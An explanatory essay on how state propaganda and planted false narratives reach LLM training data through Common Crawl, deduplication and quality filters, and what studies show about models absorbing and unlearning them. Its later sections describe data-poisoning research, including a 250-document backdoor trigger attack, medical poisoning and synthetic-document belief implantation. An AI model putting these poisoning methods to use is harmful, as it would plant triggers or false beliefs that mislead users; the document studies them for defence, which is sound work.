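People often keep using a claim after learning it was false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had volunteers read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Volunteers still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, but less so when the correction also gave another plausible cause.

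Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations (d), which express a difference between groups relative to the usual spread of answers. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but corrected groups still believed the false claim more than people who had never seen it, by 0.75 to 1.06. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, found a remaining effect of only r = −0.05, where r is a correlation. For two equal groups this converts to

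d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ −0.10

The sign of the effect depends only on how researchers code the groups. If answers follow a bell curve, a remaining effect of 0.10 means the average corrected person believes the claim more strongly than 54% of people who never encountered it. At 0.75 to 1.06, the figure is 77% to 86%. The two analyses drew on different sets of experiments, so the true size of the effect may depend heavily on the kind of claim and how researchers test belief in it.

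Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim and worse after a delay. Moscow's admissions came from the source, but 47 years after the first broadcast about Katyn and seven to nine years after the AIDS story began.

A replacement explanation probably helps because people remember events as chains of cause and effect. If a correction only denies the supposed cause of a fire or an epidemic, people may fall back on that cause because they have no other. For AIDS, saying that the virus spread to people from African primates explains more than saying only that no laboratory made it. But the virus's origin doesn't explain why the disease hit black Americans so hard, and someone who wants to know that needs a different answer.

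The Katyn admission of 1990 came without the execution order, and deniers used that gap. A good correction on Dresden has to give the true figure and explain where each false one came from. Deleting a false sentence from Wikipedia leaves no explanation, so a reader who remembers the claim will find nothing there that refutes it.

Experiments that follow people over time usually last days or weeks. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, tested beliefs up to three weeks after a correction and found that more detailed explanations had longer-lasting effects. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable after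 two weeks.

The American AIDS polls were more than 25 years apart, over 400 times as long as three weeks, so extrapolating a laboratory result that far would be guesswork. The experiments are more useful for deciding how to write a correction than for predicting how long a false belief will last.

They also give every participant in the corrected group the correction, which never happens in a whole country. Suppose that 40% of people believe a planted story and that a correction persuades half the believers who see it. If it reaches everyone, belief falls to 20%. If it reaches only 24% of believers, the share of Russian adults who knew of the Katyn admission in 2010, belief falls only to about 35%:

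40% × (1 − 0.24 × 0.5) = 35.2%

The population also changes over several decades. Someone born after 1990 had no earlier belief in the Soviet account of Katyn to correct. Their belief depends on which account, the false one or the true one, they first come across in a schoolbook, an encyclopedia or a search result.

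## How planted text gets from the web into training sets

Someone who looks up Katyn usually reads one account at a time, but a language model trains on a vast collection of pages that can include both the Soviet account and its refutation. Crawlers and filters that run mostly automatically determine which pages are included. When an editor corrects a live page, the copies that crawlers have already saved don't change.

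### Finding and storing a page

*State media control influences large language models*, a study by Waight, Yang and colleagues that Nature published in May 2026, describes how Common Crawl chose pages in 2024. Each month its software drew a roughly random sample of addresses from a much larger database, and the crawler fetched only those rather than simply following links from page to page. The addresses came from a defunct search engine, crawls of known sites and sitemaps, the lists of pages that websites publish for crawlers. A publisher can therefore improve its chances of being crawled by offering a complete sitemap.

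The Pravda network reposts Russian state media. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, counted 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes part of the increase to the sitemap and suspects that the crawler had also begun ranking the site higher. The site was also growing fast, so the crawler may simply have had more pages to sample. A single crawl holds about two billion pages, so even if one had captured all 40,000, they would have made up one page in 50,000.

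A site's link-based ranking usually changes slowly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) ranked sites by how well links connect them to the rest of the web, then compared rankings up to 15 months apart. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Established sites tend to keep their advantage, but one new network could still rise quickly because the correlation covers all sites together.

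The crawler can also find a page but fail to save its article text. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites distribute state media under other names. Their pages load articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves a page's raw HTML without running that code, so the Glassbridge pages that DFRLab checked in the archive contained no article text. Press releases on the same network didn't depend on JavaScript, and the archive did store those. If the sites were redesigned to put articles in the HTML, Common Crawl could save them too.

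Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away if they don't want AI companies to use their work, and this changes the mix of sources left in the crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a filtered collection built from Common Crawl, for state and public media. Among English pages from these outlets, the share from government-controlled ones rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold as publishers opted out. The study applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the US government's own broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

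### Why corrected pages stay in the archive

Each crawl produces a dated snapshot, and later crawls don't replace earlier ones. For example, editors removed the false account of a Warsaw death camp from English Wikipedia between May and August 2019, but C4, a widely used training set, comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. If C4 includes the article, its copy still describes a gas chamber, and later edits to Wikipedia can't change it. Another training set, the Pile, has a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, after the clean-up, but it also contains web pages crawled between 2013 and 2020, so it could hold both versions.

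Using only recent snapshots doesn't keep out old planted text, because a crawl date records when a page was collected, not when it was written. *DatedGPT* (2026), which trained models on text sorted by year of crawl, notes that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. A web page that has repeated the figure of 135,000 dead in Dresden since 2003 will appear in a 2026 snapshot as if it were new.

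Developers remove duplicates to avoid training on the same text repeatedly. The software compares wording, so it can treat two versions of an article as different documents if enough sentences have changed. If it does recognise them as near-copies, it cannot determine which one is correct. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found many copies that deduplication had missed. Two documents in C4 differed only in their spacing. RefinedWeb, another large collection, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies of its articles from other sites.

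Some developers, including FineWeb's, remove duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Removing duplicates across all snapshots would have left 58 million, so each article appears about twice on average.

### How old is the text a model learned from?

Developers usually announce a cutoff date for a model's training data. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models really reflect text from that date. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted the opening of each version, using a quantity called perplexity:

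perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words (strictly, pieces of words), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i before seeing it. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

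Models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the same month the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. RedPajama's models best predicted articles as they stood in mid-2019, even though their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched that training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. The old versions came from crawled web pages, and a Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 can contain versions going back to 2016.

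Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Models trained on a version without the repeats matched earlier Wikipedia text, because the extra copies no longer outweighed the older copies from the web. A developer who wants a correction to outweigh the original error may therefore need to include the corrected text more than once.

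The method averages over whole articles on thousands of subjects, so it can't show which version of one disputed sentence a model learned. A model that best matches the 2019 versions of articles may still have been trained on news reports of a 2022 correction. All the models in this study are at least two years old.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested how recent newer models' knowledge is. A language model drafted questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, and the researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713. They looked for dates after which a model's answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, that happened in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff of July 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got worse twice, in February 2023 and in December 2024, the second close to its declared cutoff of January 2025.

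Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude's first drop may mark the end of its main training data, with smaller updates afterwards. The drop could also occur because people keep writing about an event for years, so the latest events always have less coverage, but this should cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden one. Either way, a planted story exposed shortly before a model's cutoff may have far fewer pages refuting it than repeating it.

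### Quality filters and the final mix

Most web text never reaches a model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that its attempted reproduction of RefinedWeb's filtering rules left 13% of the text. Such rules check things like length and repetition.

Many developers then score the remaining pages with a classifier. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), classifiers meant to find educational text can favour pages that read like Wikipedia. That would help Ruwiki, Russia's altered copy of Wikipedia, whose article on the Bucha massacre has the same format as the original. The hoaxes that survived longest on Wikipedia also looked like proper articles. Quality filters left most harmful text in place in the tests described in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports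 that some text from comment sections on ordinary pages also gets through standard filters.

One count seems to show that filters favor propaganda. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nemotron, a filtered collection from the chip company NVIDIA, for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network. The search found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part and only 2 per million in the low-quality part.

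But the domain list probably caught a good deal of ordinary journalism. It matched 3,783 documents from Common Crawl for 2013, ten years before the network's English site began to grow. Two-thirds of the non-English matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have long-established news outlets with "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi estimated that only 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda. The classifier may just have recognised professional news writing.

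After filtering, developers decide how often each kind of text appears in training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. Its developers repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times, which would also have repeated any planted page in those languages.

State media matters most in small languages. Li and colleagues found that it makes up a much larger share of pages in those languages than in English, where it accounts for only 0.2% to 0.6% of FineWeb's pages.

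| Language | State and public media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |

For Uyghur, about 10% of all pages come from government-controlled outlets (the product of the two columns). Many of those pages will be routine news, so this is not the share of planted narratives. But if these outlets carried a false story, it would have few other sources to compete with.

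### Which archived pages reached a model

A page in Common Crawl may never become training data, and most developers don't publish what data they used. DFRLab looked for indirect evidence in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta with a cutoff of December 2023. They gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue the article word for word, which would suggest it had memorised the text. They chose a base model, which has had no post-training, because post-training makes memorised text harder to extract.

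| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Most pages are too recent to test |
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| RRN, a site from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No text reproduced |
| Glassbridge news pages | Stored without article text | No text reproduced |
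| Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a Glassbridge site | Stored with its text | Reproduced almost word for word |

Llama's recall of an RT article repeating the false Russian claim about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine is good evidence that the article was in its training data. DFRLab thinks the 17 captures of the article explain why Llama memorised it so well. That is likely, since repetition makes memorisation more common, but other sites may also have copied the article, which would have had the same effect.

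The RRN result is harder to interpret. Meta's filters may have removed the site, as DFRLab's account implies. But models memorise only a little of what they read. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for GPT-J, a much smaller model. If Llama had trained on every RRN page and memorised 1% of them, a test of 50 pages would still find nothing about 60% of the time:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The true rate for Llama is probably higher, because larger models memorise more. DFRLab does not say how many RRN pages it tried. The result shows that archiving alone doesn't make a text easy to extract, but it can't prove that the model never saw the site.

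DFRLab nonetheless concludes that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". The archive count alone doesn't support that confidence, especially given the RRN result. The count shows that the material is in recent snapshots, so any developer who uses them without removing it could train on it.

### Chinese state text on ordinary websites

Waight and colleagues directly searched CulturaX, an open training set that its makers had built from Common Crawl and cleaned. They compared its Chinese portion, about 189 million documents, with two sets of text that the Chinese state had coordinated. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

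They broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many two documents shared. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

Two documents that have 500 sequences each and share 100 of them score 100/500 = 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted any pair scoring 0.2 or higher as a match. To check this threshold, two assistants read a sample of pairs. Among those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying and the other 94.8%.

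About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Only 0.13% of Chinese Wikipedia articles matched on the same test. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

These figures measure how far the state's wording spread, not how far falsehoods did. A page can match because it reprints a true announcement or quotes a script to criticise it. Most matched pages shared only some passages with the official text, often because they combined several unrelated items. The method also misses paraphrases, and a complete copy of a short script can fall below the threshold if the rest of the page is long enough.

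Official phrases had spread across the Chinese web. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from known government or news websites, and the ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer.

Blocking official domains would therefore miss most of this text. The ten leading domains held 21,393 matched documents, about 0.7% of all matches, though some documents in the collection had no recorded address. Blocking every known government and news site would catch more, but it would also remove 7.64% of the whole Chinese collection, or roughly 14.5 million documents, of which about 380,000 matched. A developer would discard about 38 documents for each match removed and still keep almost nine-tenths of the matches.

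Searching for the text itself would work better where researchers have the original scripts. But removing every page that matches would also remove a historian's page that prints a forgery in full to show why it is false.

### What TildeOpen removed

Bergmanis and colleagues filtered out propaganda using both a domain filter and a much broader one, an approach they believe was new. They first removed pages in every language from blacklisted domains, including the Pravda network and Russian outlets under EU sanctions. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text.

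For the second filter, the team used a statistical method to group the Russian documents into 200 topics by the words they tended to share. They then removed every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which came to about 5% of Russian documents.

They say the first filter was a legal obligation, because the EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022. They justify the second by arguing that censorship skews Russian-language text. Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and the law also restricts what they can say about LGBT rights. Most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, so it over-represents the government's view on these subjects, while text in the other languages comes from countries where people can disagree in public.

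The second filter could not distinguish a false account from its correction. A Russian article that quotes the Duma's 2010 declaration on Katyn would probably fall under the same topic as one that blames the Germans, and the filter would remove both. It would also remove independent Russian journalists' reports on the war, including those written in exile. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural detail from forums and other public discussion.

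The filter's benefit is unknown. They did not train a second model without it, because that would have cost too much, and they did not test the finished model for political bias. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Critics object that a developer who can remove propaganda can use the same methods to remove anything else. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse AI safety methods, points out that simple keyword and domain filters work well for deleting particular facts or historical events. A Russian developer could use Tilde's topic filter to drop every document on the NKVD's killings. If the developer then released the filtered collection, others might train on it without knowing what was missing.

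Filters can also remove legitimate opinions. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators reviewed sentences that filters might remove and marked 54 to keep because they expressed political viewpoints. One annotator warned of the "loss of some political points of view".

Bergmanis and colleagues reply that the Russian state had already filtered the text by punishing people who disagreed, so leaving it alone would preserve the results of that censorship. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lends some support to the wider point that no collection is neutral. Its samples from four open pretraining sets contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. But a political lean is not a falsehood, and the lack of a neutral starting point doesn't justify every filter.

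The legal argument is weaker as a general defence because any government can pass a law, and Ruwiki's director also cites Russian law to explain its editing. The argument from censorship is better because outsiders can check whether a country jails people for contradicting the official account. It justifies treating Russian text about the war with suspicion, but not deleting the work of Russians who took the risk of contradicting that account or left the country to do so.

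A narrower filter would remove only pages that endorse specific claims historians have refuted. It would keep the Duma's declaration and drop the denials. This would take more work, because someone has to choose the claims and a program has to determine whether each page endorses them. It would also produce a list of claims that critics could dispute one by one.

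## What a model learns from planted text and whether later training removes it

Some planted pages will get past any filter, and a model will train on them. How much a planted claim changes the model's answers depends partly on how often the claim appears in the training data and how much other text contradicts it.

### How repetition stores a claim

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how individual facts enter a model's weights. They wrote 120 passages about invented things, such as a fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the continued pretraining of OLMo, a 7-billion-weight predecessor of Olmo 3. Because the facts were invented, OLMo could have learned them only from these passages.

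In one version of the experiment, each passage appeared once. In the others, it appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in the same words or reworded. The researchers removed a phrase from a sentence about the fact and measured the probability the model gave to the missing words. This probability jumped after each appearance of the passage and then began to fall. Knowledge accumulated because the next appearance came before the earlier gain had disappeared.

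They measured what survived as a share of the total gain:

retained share = (L now − L before) / (L at peak − L before)

L is the natural logarithm of the probability. Suppose L is −6 before the first passage, −4 at its peak after the last passage, and −5.5 a thousand steps later. The model has kept 0.5 of the 2-point gain, or 25%. The corresponding probabilities are 0.25%, 1.8% and 0.4%.

Chang and colleagues describe the decline as a power law, steep at first and then flatter, so a single half-life would fit it badly. Identical copies raised the probability more than reworded ones, but that gain also faded faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the run at 2,000 steps. With reworded passages, the model did almost as well on paraphrased test sentences as on the original wording. Peak recall, which favors a single much-copied article, may therefore understate how much usable knowledge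 a model gains from a story that many newspapers retell in their own words.

*Hubble* (2025) inserted text at different stages of pretraining and found that small models could forget it if it did not appear again. When the same insertions were part of a larger training set, memorisation rose more slowly with each repetition. *FictionalQA* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text.

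A planted story on the web is less likely to fade like this. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so copies from different crawls appear throughout the run. Refutations do too, but Chang's experiment did not test their effect, because no other text gave a different account of the Martian government.

### Training a model on Chinese state news

Waight and colleagues, who had found Chinese state wording in an open training set, also tested how such text affects a model. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of text.

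| Set | What it contained | How it matched the scripted news |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles based on government scripts | |
| Other state-controlled news | Articles without a government script | Broad topic, year and length |
| Ordinary web text | Random Chinese pages, excluding those that resembled state-coordinated text | Length |

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave each copy the same short instruction training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with that of a base model that had received only the instruction training, and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had made no difference, each copy's answers should have been chosen about half the time.

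After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. On their companion page, Waight and colleagues call the 6,400 examples "documents", but the examples may have come from fewer than 6,400 articles. Each example was a stretch of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the 64,000 examples came from only 41,517 articles. The 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens in total.

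The 80% figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far. Some shifts were large by the end of the full run. The base model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The model trained on other state-controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

All three sets made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary web text, so language alone cannot explain the whole result. It also had a larger effect than other state-controlled news matched for year, broad topic and length. That rules out those three features as the main explanation and suggests that something in the scripts themselves mattered, perhaps their praise or uniform phrasing. However, the topic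 matching was loose, and two articles about quite different events could both count as local politics.

The result held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. The effect also appeared with questions in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean. It was weaker when the instruction training was in Chinese, even though the instructions had the same content. A fairly small amount of later training can therefore reduce the slant.

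Waight and colleagues warn that recent training text probably has more influence on a model, and theirs was trained on the scripted news after all its original pretraining. A commercial model's training data would mix such text with everything else. Favourable answers can also be true, and false ones can come from sources other than state scripts. For example, when asked about local elections, the model trained on ordinary web text described China's electoral system as multi-party. The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model's political slant, but it did not test whether a model adopts a particular planted story.

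### What the 250-document study measured

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models of four sizes, the largest with 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with only 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

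For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to attack. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data.

But the study measured a response to a trigger, which does not show that 250 web pages can implant a belief. A rare trigger phrase has almost no competing text, while a page blaming Germany for Katyn competes with many that blame the NKVD. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. *Hubble* found that a larger training set diluted memorised text, so the constant number of documents is probably not a general rule about what models learn.

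Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested something closer to a planted narrative, because the text they inserted made false medical claims. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with such text, about six times the share in Souly's largest model, made models more likely to produce harmful medical statements. The affected models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

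### How deeply a false claim takes hold

A model can repeat a false sentence without using it anywhere else, so Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model applies a false claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements. They call this "belief depth", which is separate from whether a model believes anything in the human sense.

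The researchers further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true. They did this for 24 claims, one at a time. Some were plausible news items, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Models learned most of the claims well. A model that had learned the wrong oven temperature for cakes could apply it when writing software for an oven. Models generally kept to their claims through a four-turn debate with another AI model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In tests on a different model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning switched from one side to the other in at most 10% of cases. Models kept to the absurd claims less reliably, often rejecting them when asked to check a text for errors.

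Slocum and colleagues tested 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to adopt the false claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Waight's 6,400 examples fall in the same range, though a change in slant is easier to produce than a detailed false belief. We can't infer from either number how many web pages a state would need. Slocum's models were trained on the documents after all their original training, and in the standard experiment the documents made up half of the new text, none of which refuted them.

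| Study | When the text went in | Amount | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | During pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger phrase |
| Alber and colleagues | During pretraining | 0.001% of tokens | More harmful medical statements |
| Waight and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 6,400 examples | More favourable answers about China |
| Slocum and colleagues | After post-training | 2,000–10,000 documents | Use and defence of a specific false claim |

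A claim took hold more easily if the model already assigned it a fairly high probability. This is worrying because a good planted narrative resembles Slocum's plausible news items far more than the false law of gravity. The Soviet account of Katyn, for example, blamed the Germans, which does not conflict with anything basic that a model has learned about the war, since German troops did massacre civilians across the occupied Soviet Union.

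Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared claims trained into the weights with claims supplied in a prompt, mainly using the much smaller Qwen3-8B. When a user objected and cited authoritative sources, models abandoned claims from the prompt more readily than claims in the weights, even when they had been trained to accept whatever facts the prompt gave them. A falsehood in the weights may be harder to argue away than one in the prompt.

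Training on a single false claim also made the models worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones, although their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. The damage probably came from the intensity of the training, which used 10,000 documents on one claim. A few planted pages among billions of others are unlikely to have the same effect.

### Whether warnings and denials help

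A page that debunks a planted story usually has to repeat it. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of each training document to test whether it would stop a model from learning the false part. In the short version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In a longer version, they also identified which parts were false.

The warnings weakened the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the same models easily recognised them as false. One likely reason is that the sentences below the warning still assert the claim, and the model has to predict them.

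A one-line disclaimer on a website that posts the forged Dresden order may therefore do little to protect a model from the forgery. A proper refutation could work better. In the experiment, a warning came before a document of around 500 tokens that treated the claim as true. A historian's article on the order would give the authentic figures and explain that the forger added a zero, so a model would also learn to predict the correct account. Slocum and colleagues did not train on such articles, and how well they work is still unknown.

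One kind of framing did prevent the belief from forming. Some training conversations included an instruction that said the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When that instruction was removed, the model no longer treated them as true. Slocum and colleagues suspect that it had learned to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. But web pages rarely include such instructions.

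Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none at all, and models learned the claims about equally well in each case. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. Earlier research had suggested that models learn to favour trustworthy-looking sources, so this one experiment doesn't settle whether a source's apparent standing matters. If the result holds more widely, a famous scientist's signature on a false report, or a respected historian's name on its refutation, would add little to either document's effect in training. Consistency between documents mattered more, which could favour a state that can make many outlets repeat the same account.

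Models sometimes respond to a source's reliability when it is stated in a prompt. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong hints on multiple-choice questions and varied the stated accuracy of the source.

| Model | Followed the hint at 20% stated accuracy | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

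Gemma's high figure may be reasonable, since the source it followed claims to be right 90% of the time. Other results are harder to defend. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards the answer of a source described as never correct, when they should have moved away from it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models did not revise their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, and popularity influenced them slightly more than reliability did. These experiments all tested how models respond to information in a prompt, and a model may handle the same information differently in training.

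### Whether only full retraining removes a false claim

Experiments on later training suggest that a developer who discovers a planted story in a model doesn't necessarily have to train a new one from the beginning, at least if the aim is to get accurate answers. This is so even though nobody can simply delete a claim from the weights.

Further training on ordinary text weakens some of what a model has learned, but often slowly. Souly and colleagues gave a model a second kind of trigger, which made it switch from English to German. The trigger gradually became less reliable as they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. They did not test whether either trigger would survive realistic post-training.

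Models can also retain memorised passages through later training. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared an open model called Comma with a version trained on 30 billion more tokens, or 1.5% of the original amount. When prompted with openings from Comma's original training collection, Comma reproduced a passage of at least 50 tokens from that collection in 13.6% of its outputs, and the later version did so in 11.4%. However, a third of the new training text came from the old collection, so the later version was still training on some material it might otherwise have forgotten. A model could also forget an article's exact words but retain its claim.

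Training aimed at a particular claim is more promising. Slocum and colleagues replaced true beliefs that models had learned in pretraining with false ones, using a tiny fraction of the text. For most claims, simple tests of the model's internal activity then classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. If later training can do this, accurate documents should also be able to replace a planted story. The truth may have an advantage, since it fits better with the rest of what the model has learned. Both points are inferences, because the experiments did not try to repair a model that had picked up a falsehood from the web.

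Direct editing of the weights did much worse. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, which changes the link between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital. They inserted each false account as a set of single-sentence edits, but the model often absorbed one detail without the rest, and adding more edits brought no consistent improvement. Correcting a falsehood would involve a similar problem. To correct Katyn, a developer would have to change the killers, the date, the meaning of the Burdenko report and the reason the victims had papers from 1941.

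There is less evidence on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the effect of specific training text without damaging a model's quality. Complete forgetting would also be undesirable here, because a model with no knowledge of the Soviet account could not explain to a user why it is false.

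Correct answers would not prove that the old claim had left the weights. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues changed the model's answers by training it on false claims, but still found internal differences between most of those claims and true statements. Only the most plausible claims escaped detection. These differences don't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the claims, but they show that a model's answers may not reveal everything training has left behind. A model that has learned the correct account of Katyn could keep traces of the Soviet one, which might resurface under an unusual prompt or after more training.

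A developer who needs to guarantee that no trace remains would therefore have good reason to retrain the model from scratch. But retraining on the same web text would bring the planted story back unless the developer first removed the pages that endorse it or added enough accurate ones to outweigh them. For a story that historians have already exposed, further training on accurate documents is a much cheaper first step. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 generating 40,000 documents for each claim, not counting training.

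Planted narratives are harder to find when no one already knows what they claim. Slocum's models often revealed their implanted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, but the researchers think this worked because the synthetic documents used so many words expressing surprise. Most planted narratives are written to sound unsurprising, so the same question probably wouldn't reveal them.

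## What chatbots repeat from memory and from live search

A chatbot can repeat a false account of Katyn from its weights or from a page it has just fetched, and the two answers can look the same. A falsehood in the weights is likely to last longer, because the company running the chatbot can block a bad page at once, while changing the weights takes further training. Anyone who has downloaded an open model also keeps the old weights.

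NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) suggests that the correction lag for fetched material can be short. In mid-July 2026 the American broadcaster tested the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. By the time it published its findings on 30 August, about six weeks later, Microsoft's Bing no longer produced summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft, so the lag was six weeks or so at most. But withholding a summary doesn't remove the false pages, and a differently worded question might still bring them up.

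### Separating memory from retrieval

The most direct test is to ask the same question with web search off and then on. If the false claim appears only with search on, it probably came from a fetched page. If it appears with search off, the model either learned it in training or made it up. Asking several times helps tell these apart, because an invented detail is more likely to change between answers.

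The question must also be neutral. NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A model that accepts this premise may have learned nothing about the monastery, since the falsehood was in the question.

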